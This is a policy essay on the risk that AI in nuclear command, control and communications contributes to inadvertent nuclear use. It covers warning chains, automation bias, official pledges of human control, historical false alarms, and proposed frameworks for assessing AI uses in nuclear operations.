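# Keeping AI from causing inadvertent nuclear use: proposed reforms to doctrine, procurement, testing and training

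## How a missile warning becomes a launch decision, and where AI enters

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, networks, staffs and procedures that a nuclear-armed state uses to detect an attack, inform its leader and send orders to its nuclear forces. Nine states maintain some version of it: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Computers have done part of this work for decades. More recently, military officials, most openly in the United States, have said they want newer artificial intelligence (AI) to help. They mostly mean software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by an engineer.

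Inadvertent nuclear use happens when legitimate leaders order a strike because of false or misread information, for example when a president retaliates for an attack that is not under way. False alarms between 1979 and 1995 presented officers with such information, though none led to a launch order. Accidental use results from a malfunction, such as a fault that launches a missile nobody ordered. Unauthorised use is a launch by people without a valid order, such as a rogue crew. Most official safeguards on AI promise only that a human will decide, which does not by itself rule out inadvertent use, since a human makes that decision too. Reformers have therefore proposed more specific measures, from limits on what AI may do to changes in doctrine, procurement, testing and training. Judging these proposals requires understanding what happens between a sensor's first signal and a launch order.

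### From sensor to order

Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) describe the American sequence in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. They inferred parts of the sequence because much of the system is secret.

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor and send the data to command centres in near-real time. Ground radars track the missile once it rises into view, and aircraft such as the E-3 Sentry can fill gaps. Signal-processing software compares these data with preset thresholds, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic trajectory, and automatically generates an alert when the data cross one.

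The American system requires at least two independent sensor systems to register a threat, a rule known as dual phenomenology. A satellite that detects a hot plume over a missile field, for example, does not trigger an alert until a second system, such as a radar, also detects an object in flight. The rule delays the alert, because a ground radar cannot detect the missile until it has risen above the horizon. It protects well against a fault in one sensor, but less well against a fault in whatever combines the sensors' data, and combining sensor data is one of the jobs that analysts most expect to be given to AI.

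Alerts then go over secure channels to places such as the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, where senior officials check them against other sources and judge whether the threat is credible. If they think it is, they confer with the president. Software at US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, and at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for attacks on the continent, lays out response options and their consequences. Only the president can order nuclear use. Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* explains that the president gives the order verbally, rather than by pressing a button, and that it passes down a hierarchy of officers. Pre-programmed systems then compose the authenticated message to the forces, so crews can tell the order is genuine.

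All of these steps must be finished before the missile lands. An intercontinental missile takes half an hour at most, according to Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official who spoke in a January 2025 debate reported by Breaking Defense. Public accounts of how that time is divided among the steps are much less certain. Detection and confirmation take the first minutes, sending the order and launching take the last, and the president has the time in between to decide. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have six minutes. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast would leave the president less time.

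Time pressure is greatest under launch on warning, which means launching after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has landed. For example, a president might fire land-based missiles while the incoming warheads are still over the Arctic, to avoid losing those missiles in their silos. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that timelines in this case may shrink to "mere minutes", whereas leaders may have days or weeks in other scenarios. The time pressure therefore comes partly from the speed of missiles and partly from a choice of doctrine. A later section covers proposals to change the doctrine.

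Timings for other states are harder to find. Russia, like the United States, runs a large, decades-old network under a single decision-maker. Its land-based missiles and the American ones cover the same distance, so its half-hour timeline is probably similar. China's system is simpler and has little Cold War hardware to refit, which Saltini and colleagues think lets it adopt new technology quickly. India assigns the decision to a Nuclear Command Authority, whose Political Council is chaired by the prime minister. Pakistan has a National Command Authority, also under its prime minister, with a military staff called the Strategic Plans Division. Both countries keep their command hubs close to the political centre and have less infrastructure, which raises concern about single points of failure. Because they share a border, a missile between them would fly for far less than half an hour, and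 a council would have to confer in less time than an American president has to decide alone.

### Trusting the machine too much, or too little

At nearly every step of this sequence, a person reads something that software has prepared. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and it can lead to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on wrong machine advice. For example, a watch officer forwards an attack warning because the software has classified a satellite launch as a missile salvo. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when staff leave a corrupted radar feed unchecked because the monitoring software has flagged no fault. Algorithm aversion is the opposite problem, in which a person rejects correct machine advice in favour of their own judgement. A commander who expects an attack might,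 for instance, overrule a system that has correctly labelled a launch harmless. Trainers and designers aim for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the system's reliability in the case at hand.

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon working group on autonomy in weapons, opposed Mineiro in the January 2025 debate. He pointed out that nobody has a training data set for nuclear war. He argued that AI systems cope badly with situations outside their training data, so a warning system might predict well through years of peace, leading staff to stop checking it, and then fail in its first real crisis.

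Models have become better at unfamiliar problems since he spoke, which weakens the general claim. The narrower claim still holds because there is no record of nuclear wars to test a model against, however capable it is. Scharre's examples of over-trust came from conventional war, commercial aviation and self-driving cars. The same mechanism plausibly applies in a nuclear command post, since a nuclear warning system also accumulates a long quiet record. But the error rates would not carry over, because a driver watches the road alone, while a warning centre has several people and several sensors. Car crashes therefore can't be used to estimate how often such a team would be fooled.

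### What AI does in each part of the system

Public statements on whether AI is already in NC3 seem to contradict each other. In January 2025, Breaking Defense described nuclear command as the one area that had stayed "off-limits" to the US military's experiments with AI. That September, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. The same month, Mishra and Reiner (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that automation and AI had been integral to nuclear operations for decades.

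Much of the conflict comes from different definitions of AI. Mishra and Reiner count rule-based software as AI, including deterministic systems, in which the same input always produces the same output. Nuclear planners have historically preferred these systems because people can follow and verify the systems' reasoning. The other two sources seem to use the term for newer machine-learning systems, and there is little public evidence of these in NC3.

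Early-warning systems apply rules to satellite and radar data to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result to human operators for validation. The American network, Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment, merges the raw feeds and characterises threats automatically. The best public example of a newer system is Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Mishra and Reiner's account of Pathfinder relies on a 2021 press report and does not establish what part the tool plays in assessing a nuclear attack. Saltini and colleagues, drawing on official documents, expect AI to fuse sensor data to reduce false alarms, confirm threats sooner and distinguish warheads from decoys. The alert thresholds, the error rates and any use of learned models in the live warning chain are not public.

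**Planning.** Older planning software works from fixed flight profiles and predetermined logistics. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review listed "adaptive nuclear planning" among the functions of NC3. Saltini and colleagues interpret this short phrase as suggesting tools that keep generating and re-ranking strike options as intelligence comes in. Scharre and his co-author Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in June 2026 that the Pentagon uses AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in conventional war, most notably in its recent operations in Iran. The nuclear war plans are secret, as is any role AI has in them.

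**Decision support.** A decision-support system analyses information and recommends or ranks options, leaving the choice to a person. Existing software tracks the readiness of nuclear forces without anyone polling the units, and presents options to leaders under time pressure. There is no public information on whether any of it uses machine learning. Officials have spoken most openly about wanting AI for decision support. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not directly mention AI. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then commander of STRATCOM, told a Senate subcommittee that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate" decision-making, and STRATCOM's posture statement that year included a section on NC3 and AI for the first time.

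Whether acceleration helps a leader is in dispute, and Cotton's phrase is compatible with either outcome. Mineiro argued that faster analysis with AI gives the leader more time for judgement, because less is spent working out what is happening. Braulio Fausto, a disarmament adviser at Mexico's UN mission, warned that fast processing could instead compress timelines and leave less room for deliberation and de-escalation. He was speaking at a November 2026 forum covered in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (Karim, 2026). The two differ over who gets the time saved. If procedure reserves it for the leader, Mineiro is right. If staffs come to expect a quicker answer, or the adversary speeds up as well, the leader gains no time and may lose some.

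**Communications.** American NC3 systems used floppy disks until 2019, and officers still relay much information by voice over secure phones. Software already composes launch messages once a human has decided. Saltini and colleagues think AI could help move messages through alternative pathways when an enemy is jamming, intercepting or attacking them, because people can't do this fast enough. Cotton has said he wants to share information with allies more quickly. The details of routing and authentication are secret.

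**Cyber defence.** Scharre and Depp told War on the Rocks that progress on nuclear AI had not stopped, and gave NC3 cybersecurity as their example. The tools' functions are not public. An AI tool that misses an intruder could let false data into the warning picture and so contribute to inadvertent use, though cyber defence may still be the safest of the five uses.

The most recent informed judgement of this work's priority comes from the same interview, in which Scharre and Depp said that integrating AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. A year earlier, Saltini and colleagues had concluded that integration of cutting-edge AI was "highly likely" to be under way, in part because the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic were working with the US nuclear weapons laboratories. That inference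 is weak, because the two companies described research and the evaluation of models, and the laboratories do not run the warning or command systems. The later judgement deserves more weight, although Scharre and Depp are also outside analysts and were describing the department's priorities. A low priority in 2026 is compatible with Cotton's wishes of 2025, and a budget could change it.

AI may also influence what a leader is told even if a ministry keeps it out of every system on its NC3 list. Shanahan considers this indirect route almost certain, though he argues from how the systems connect and has no documented case. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and far more ordinary military networks and sensors feed into them or could. A computer-vision model that labels objects in satellite images (his example is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017) or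 a language model that helps a staff officer scope a problem can influence an assessment that later goes into a nuclear briefing. The people at the briefing may not know that AI was involved. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

### What governments have promised

Governments have responded mainly with statements about human control. The wording comes from Shanahan, from Mishra and Reiner, from an act of Congress, and from UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025).

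| Statement | What has to stay human | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| France, UK and US, working paper, 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | National policy; no mention of AI |
| US and China, 16 November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Non-binding |
| US Congress, defence authorisation act, December 2024 | "positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions | Statement of national policy |
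| STRATCOM, March 2025 | A human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | Testimony on policy |
| UN General Assembly, 1 December 2025 | "human control and oversight" over NC3 systems, with or without AI | Non-binding |

These texts cover different stages of the chain. The US-China statement covers only the decision, and the congressional one covers what happens after it. The 2022 formula and STRATCOM's version of it also cover informing the decision, the stage where automation bias causes harm, but neither explains which actions are critical or what counts as involvement in them. American officials have also been inconsistent about the formula. The State Department included it in an early draft of its political declaration on responsible military uses of AI, Shanahan notes, but the published version does not mention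 nuclear weapons.

The UN text is the broadest, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea among the opponents. France and Britain voted against the text even though it quoted their own policy. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the text or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

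Several of the same governments have themselves promised human control, so their votes don't show a wish to automate. Mennesson and Harjani connect the result to the nuclear states' resistance to outside regulation of their weapons. But the votes do limit what the resolution can achieve. The Assembly urged nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control, and it left them to put that control into practice.

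Countries made more statements of this kind in 2026. UN members held their first exchange on military AI in Geneva in June, though it concerned military uses in general (Klare, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, 2026). On 19 October, India told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). In December, 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. The nuclear powers did not attend (Periódico Zócalo, *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*, 2026).

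Suppose a state honours all of this. Fusion software meets a pattern it has never seen and labels a large conventional missile launch as a nuclear attack. Satellites and radars both correctly confirm that there are objects in flight. Officers check the alert against other sources, some of which rely on the same software. The president hears three options, asks two questions and orders one of the options, and officers authenticate and send the order by hand. A human made the decision, humans took positive actions to execute it, and a human was in the loop throughout. The state has kept nearly every promise in the table and still used nuclear weapons inadvertently. Only the clause about "informing" might have led officers to catch the error, and only if someone had written down beforehand what they had to check, against which independent evidence and with how much time.

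None of the five texts settles those points or requires anyone to tell the leader which parts of the information came from AI. UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 mentions automation bias, but lists it among the technical limitations of AI systems that affect training data and algorithm design. Automation bias is a habit of the people who use these systems, so a state could fix its data and algorithms without reducing it. Shanahan wants military and intelligence leaders to start studying these influences in detail now, because in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence.

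## What past false alarms and weapon accidents show

Nuclear warning staffs in the United States, the Soviet Union and Russia have received false reports of attack. American investigators described the failures of 1979 and 1980 in enough detail to show which safeguards worked. Air-defence crews with conventional weapons have made similar mistakes and fired. None of these cases involved machine learning. The nuclear false alarms occurred in the kind of system that reformers want to protect, though the software was much simpler. Air-defence crews had less time and fewer people to consult than a nuclear command post would, so their error rates do not carry over to one, though the same kinds of error may.

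### Alarms that began with a real object

In several cases a sensor correctly detected something, but software or staff mistook it for a missile. The earliest well-known example dates from 5 October 1960, when a new American radar at Thule in Greenland reported a mass attack. Its beam had bounced off the rising moon. Officers at NORAD doubted the report partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York that day. Engineers later changed the system to reject echoes from so far away.

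On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, misidentified a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit as a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon phoned Colonel William Odom, an aide to President Carter's national security adviser, at four in the morning. He called the experience "chilling" and said it made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes left, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In March 1980 the Soviet Union did launch four missiles, in a training exercise. Odom told his superior in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the projected track of one covered a fan-shaped area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Both events led to a threat assessment conference, a call that brings in senior figures such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

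The best-known false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported missiles launched from the United States. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* traces the error to sunlight. The satellites viewed the American missile fields at a glancing angle, and shortly after midnight in Moscow the sun, a satellite and the fields lined up so that high clouds reflected as much light as possible. The system had entered service only the year before, so this may have been the first time the alignment occurred. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the bunker monitoring the satellites, judged the alarm false. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, calls his decision a guess based on gut instinct, but he also reasoned that a real American strike would be massive, and his system showed only a few missiles. Soviet changes after the incident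 are less well documented than the American repairs.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a research rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had given notice, but the notice never reached the radar crew. Celeo Ramirez, writing on a Times of Israel blog, counts this as a case of hesitation preventing catastrophe, because President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated and he did not use it. But Russian officers also kept tracking the rocket and could see within minutes that it was not heading for Russia, which explains the outcome at least as well. The obvious remedy was to get such notices to radar crews.

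### Alarms that began inside the computers

On 9 November 1979, NORAD staff accidentally fed a test scenario into the computers that were handling live warning data, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office. Other accounts say the scenario came from a training tape or a test disk.

The false attack was convincing because someone had designed it to resemble a real one. Wright (2015) writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that operators had seen false warnings before, but this one looked like an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missile silos. The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War* reports that ten fighter aircraft took off and the crews of about 1,000 missile silos went on alert. Officers established that the alarm was false by checking with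 the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing.

Accounts differ on how long this took. *Defensive Watch*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, says NORAD noticed and corrected the error within three minutes. The National Security Archive says eight minutes passed between screens showing 1,400 missiles and NORAD concluding that no attack was under way. The two may be timing different steps, but the Archive's figure seems more reliable because it draws on declassified records. Eight minutes is longer than the six Reagan expected to have for his decision.

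UPI (2019) reports that NORAD's commander later said the exact failure couldn't be replicated. NORAD fixed the problem anyway by spending $16 million on a separate test facility, so that nobody would need to run tests on the live system.

The false warnings of 1980 came instead from a faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled NORAD's messages to other command posts. NORAD checked its lines to these posts by constantly sending a filler message, which had the same format as a real attack warning but with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began to replace some zeros with twos at random. On 28 May the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, according to a Pentagon document released by the National Security Archive. This was too brief for anyone to act on, though NORAD started an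 investigation.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June the SAC display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later 200. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reconstructed what happened next. SAC staff phoned NORAD, whose own screens were clear. SAC's duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, as his instructions required on any indication of attack. Within minutes every command post had decided that the data were false. The satellites and radars, some of which also reported directly to the posts, had detected nothing. The displayed missiles didn't follow any sequence that a real attack would produce, and the posts were receiving different numbers.

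The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, mainly to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the standard steps for such a conference included preparing the Pacific Command's airborne command post for take-off. As a result, the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was coming, and Soviet observers might have noticed it.

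Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The error recurred, and SAC's crews started their engines again. This time staff did not escalate the incident to a threat assessment conference, according to *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day.

NORAD changed the equipment and the procedures. New software checked that each outgoing message matched the data put in. A new display let NORAD's staff see, for the first time, what they were sending to the other posts. The filler message no longer had space for missile numbers. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers on any indication of attack, but now, under most conditions, had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first. Another document from the National Security Archive explains that commanders also introduced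 a watch condition called Voice Tell. It kept a secure phone line open beside the computer links so that staff could override a false indication by voice.

AI errors may look more like the test scenario of 1979 than the random digits of 1980. A model that fuses sensor data is supposed to turn scattered signals into a coherent picture, so the picture may be coherent even when it is wrong. If every post received the model's output, they would all see the same picture. Staff would then lose two of the clues that helped them in June 1980, the implausible pattern and the disagreement between posts. They could still check the sensors directly, unless the same model processed that data too.

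### Whether the repairs worked

Hart and Goldwater published counts of missile display conferences, the first and lowest level of call in which the command posts evaluate a signal.

| Period | Routine conferences | Conferences on a possible threat to North America |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 |
| January to June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 |

The yearly rate of conferences on possible threats rose by about three-quarters, and the rate of routine ones nearly tripled. But the counts stop on 30 June 1980, before NORAD had completed most of the repairs, so they can't show whether the repairs worked.

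A longer series would not settle the question either. The routine conferences all came from a physical signal or a change in how the sensors were set up, so a rise in their number could reflect more Soviet launches or more sensitive satellites. The repairs instead addressed faults in computers and communications, which NORAD spokesmen thought happened two or three times a year. Nobody had kept records of those faults before June 1980, so there is no baseline.

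In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, Bowsher (1985), the head of GAO, told a House subcommittee that NORAD had addressed the deficiencies behind the failures of 1979 and 1980, but that "false events have not stopped". This suggests that the repairs fixed particular faults without ridding the whole system of false warnings. In its 1981 report, GAO had called the test-data and chip failures preventable, but said that false launch indications from the sensors could occur again because no system could cover every exception.

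Bowsher also found that NORAD's computers and those at the other three command posts still processed data differently, so the same input could produce different assessments. The Air Force had known about this since 1980 and had resolved about half of the differences. Disagreement between posts helped staff recognise the false data in June 1980, but it is a weaker clue if posts also disagree when nothing is wrong. Replacing the computers took far longer than the repairs. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that no phase of the five modernisation programmes was in operation after almost eight years.

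### Two similar weapons, two ways of using them

Comparing the Army's Patriot with the Navy's AEGIS gives a rough idea of how organisations shape trust in a machine. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar, classify them and guide interceptors to them. Their modes range from manual identification to firing without human action, though an operator can halt the engagement. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue that the two services taught their crews to use these very similar systems in opposite ways.

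The Army's 2002 guidance for Patriot made automatic engagement the default because a crew facing a ballistic missile has very little time to decide. Critics said the training stressed rote drills over judgement. Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had also given crews a reason to trust the system.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it misclassified coalition aircraft, nobody caught the errors in time, and three people died. In some of the incidents the system was only in semi-automatic mode, so a human made a commission error by confirming the engagement of a wrongly identified target. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and found a chain of human and machine failures. It faulted the operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software, and recommended more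 operator control.

The Navy tended to rely on human judgment over automation. Several qualified sailors help identify each radar track, and they can do it by hand even when AEGIS is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned crews that the equipment for identifying friend or foe, which sends a radio query that friendly aircraft should answer, might not be working. But the same manual told crews to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and the right reply did not come.

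The comparison shows that a ministry can influence how much its operators trust a machine, but not that the Navy's approach is safer. Both services have had lethal failures, fifteen years apart and in different kinds of combat, and Kahn and colleagues don't give the number of correct engagements needed to calculate either service's error rate. They conclude that no organisational choice is fail-safe.

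The Patriot record is most relevant to nuclear command in decisions about defaults. Like Patriot crews, SAC's duty controller before June 1980 had a default that favoured acting quickly on a machine's report. His action was reversible because crews can shut down their engines, whereas a Patriot crew can't undo a hit on an aircraft.

### What went wrong on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with AEGIS, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing nearly 300 people. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian fighter. They were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, had been warned by intelligence of an assault that weekend, and knew that an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

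Kania treats the shootdown as a case of excessive trust in AEGIS. She says the system misidentified the airliner as a fighter, and the crew failed to challenge it, partly because the user interface was so complex. Kahn and colleagues instead say that AEGIS correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing, while the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, mostly supports Kahn and colleagues. The ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian code, and investigators found that AEGIS had worked as designed. They thought stress and expectation had distorted what the crew saw. But Kania is right that the equipment contributed. An operator read a military code on his console, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, where the airliner had just taken off. The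 ship's large screens did not show altitude, and the investigators recommended looking for a way to add it.

The crew expected an attack and misread the evidence to fit that expectation. Algorithm aversion is therefore also the wrong label, because there is no sign that they noticed the correct identification and preferred their own.

A nuclear warning centre has several people where a car has one driver, but the extra people help only if they look at the evidence separately. The Vincennes also had several people on the task, and once a false report of a descending fighter was circulating, the others worked from it.

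### How much credit human judgement deserves

Many writers infer from these cases that human judgement has prevented nuclear war and that AI would remove that judgement. A 2026 article from the Irregular Warfare Center, part of the US Defense Department, warns that algorithms may be dismantling the "human margin" that averted disaster in 1983. Nathan Orlando goes further in "Salvific User Error" (2026), published in *Survival*, the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies. He defends human deviation from instructions, citing the role of human judgement in averting nuclear use.

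No false alarm has led to nuclear use, but that record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If each of the eight main alarms, from Thule to the Norwegian rocket, had independently carried a 31 per cent chance of ending in nuclear use, all eight would still have ended safely about one time in twenty. Hardly anyone believes the risk was that high, but that judgement rests on what we know about the safeguards, because the outcomes alone can't rule it out. After the June 1980 alarms, according to Time, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer information, a degree of confidence that eight safe outcomes could not support.

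The sample also has survivorship bias. If one of these alarms had led to a full-scale nuclear war, there might be nobody left to compile the list. Anyone studying the record will therefore find that no alarm led to such a war, whether the safeguards were excellent or people were just lucky.

Even the degree of danger is disputed. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980, because people had corrected the machines' mistake. Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* uses their findings to dispute the claim that the alarms nearly led to war. But Bowsher told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These judgements concern different steps in the response. Bomber crews started their engines, but nobody convened a missile attack conference, the level of call that includes the president. Likewise,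 if Petrov had reported an attack in 1983, his superiors would still have had to decide what to do, so his judgement may have been one of several barriers.

Much of what worked was routine. In June 1980 officers compared the display with direct sensor data and phoned each other. None of them had to defy an order, and a Pentagon account credits them with acting "in accordance with established directives". The fix then required SAC, under most conditions, to make this comparison before an alert. The 147 conferences on possible threats in eighteen months also made nobody famous, so it is easy to overestimate how often safety has depended on a person like Petrov.

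People also caused several of the errors, such as loading the test scenario in 1979 and failing to pass on Norway's notice in 1995. During another test of NORAD's computers, an operator's mistake at a ground station led staff in Australia to set a switch wrongly, and test data went out as real data. The test team recognised the error and staff followed normal procedure, according to a document from the National Security Archive.

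Petrov's reasoning would not always have worked either. He expected a real attack to involve a great many missiles, but NORAD's screens showed 1,400 during the 1979 false alarm, so an officer applying his test would have taken that attack as genuine. The Vincennes crew also departed from their system's report, which was correct, and killed everyone on the airliner. A ministry can't instruct its officers to depart from a system's report only when they are right to do so.

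Still, Orlando's position has some merit. Hart and Goldwater asked whether any checklist could cover every scenario, and whether controllers' training balanced checklists and judgement well enough. They also worried that staff busy tracing false data might miss a real attack hidden by it. No written rule settles all such cases in advance. But officers can express doubt without breaking the rules. NORAD already sent its own confidence assessment with its warnings, so officers had an authorised way to report what the sensors showed and say that they did not believe it.

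## Deciding which nuclear tasks AI may do

A defence ministry that wants rules for AI in NC3 has to begin by sorting the possible uses, because a rule strict enough for software that recommends a nuclear strike would make no sense for software that schedules truck repairs. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) describes a range of uses, from a computer that decides to launch, which Lin calls absurd, to auto-complete in a staff officer's word processor, which nobody objects to. Most serious proposals fall between the two.

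Researchers have published several methods for sorting these proposals, all based on expert judgement. There is no public evidence that ministries that sort their AI uses have fewer accidents or less automation bias than those that do not. The methods are still useful because officials who follow them have to state what could go wrong before they buy anything.

### How the published methods work

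The most detailed study is *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, which CNA, a US research organisation, produced for the State Department. McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) listed how the United States, Russia and China use AI in nuclear operations, sketched the forces each might have around 2035, and then held two one-day workshops on how those forces might interact in a crisis. They concluded that AI could raise nuclear risk through technical faults, the way people and machines work together, and its effect on leaders' decisions.

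If a headquarters loses contact with several warning sensors, the cause could be an attack or a broken cable. A warning model that wrongly flags an attack has a technical fault. Even when the software works, a leader can misunderstand its output. Asked whether an enemy nuclear attack is "likely", the model might output "yes" because its estimate is just above 50 per cent, but the leader might take the word to mean nearly certain. Leaders' decisions also matter because outsiders can count a country's tanks but can't easily tell how good its software is. A leader who overrates his own AI might order a nuclear attack in the false belief that he would benefit.

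McDonnell and colleagues also list four areas in which AI could reduce risk, and five in which it could either reduce or increase risk. They don't rank uses from safe to dangerous, because a similar effort failed. Scholars of international relations once tried to classify weapons as offensive or defensive, and gave up because they could not agree. Barbed wire, for example, protects a trench but also helps an attacker hold captured ground.

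Lin offers a checklist instead. In his view a use is less risky if:

- mistakes have minor consequences;
- companies are pursuing something similar, so there is experience to draw on;
- people have time to review the output;
- there is a clear ground truth, meaning a right answer to check the output against;
- the rest of the system can carry on without the AI;
- some independent mechanism can limit the damage if the AI fails.

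He thinks these conditions measure different things and can't go on a single scale, so officials should look at which ones a use of AI meets. A use makes more sense if it meets more of the conditions.

Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, proposes judging three variables together: the model's properties, the job it does in or near NC3, and the amount of human control and redundancy around it. Redundancy here means a second way of doing the job if the AI fails. She thinks these variables could be used to quantify risk, but she gives no scale. Her threshold is that an AI failure should never have catastrophic consequences.

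Unlike a checklist, a threshold can rule out a use by itself. Lin points out that an AI that launched missiles would be less dangerous if missiles launched by accident could be disabled. He isn't recommending such a system, but a ministry that merely counted conditions could approve a dangerous tool because it met four of the six. Saltini's threshold would exclude that tool however well it did on everything else. The threshold is hard to apply because nobody can prove that a failure will never contribute to a catastrophe. In practice, officials would have to judge whether an independent check would catch the failure in time. A person who sees only the AI's output is not an independent check, because automation bias may lead that person to accept it.

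The most concrete plan for sorting the tasks is *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a 2025 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, a US think tank. Five bodies would write a standard guidance document: the Pentagon's offices for nuclear deterrence and for policy, STRATCOM, the military research agency DARPA, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the warheads. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it to each proposed use. They would assess how often a model presents made-up information as fact, how far operators defer to it, and how it and its operators behave during a cyberattack.

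DARPA and the Pentagon's AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, either as members or on a subcommittee. The Defense and Energy departments approve requirements for the arsenal through this council. The memo contains no cost estimate for these proposals. Its only cost figure, at least $1.7 trillion over 30 years, is for modernising the nuclear forces.

One weakness of the plan is that STRATCOM would help write the rules and apply them to tools it would use itself. It knows nuclear operations better than anyone, but its commander in 2025 wanted AI to speed up decisions. An assessor with no stake in the tool would be more credible, which is one argument for independent fail-safe reviews.

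### Three uses, and where the methods disagree

Lin's judgements cover only part of the table below. He treats maintenance as low-stakes and recommending courses of action as high-stakes and hard to check. The other entries apply his conditions to three uses that officials are likely to encounter.

| Condition | Predictive maintenance | AI fusion of warning data | Language model drafting options in a crisis |
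|---|---|---|---|
| Minor consequences | Usually | No | No |
| Commercial equivalent | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Time to review | Yes | Minutes | Minutes |
| Clear ground truth | Yes, the part fails or it doesn't | For test and space launches, not for attacks | No |
| System works without it | Yes | If the old software stays in service | If staff still practise drafting |
| Independent way to limit damage | Inspection | Direct calls to sensor sites | Advisers, until the leader gives the order |

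**Predictive maintenance** means estimating when a part will fail so that crews can replace it just beforehand. Lin expects errors to cause minor inconvenience. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that most of the 30 specialists at a February 2025 workshop agreed there was little risk. But McDonnell and colleagues put maintenance among the uses whose effect is uncertain.

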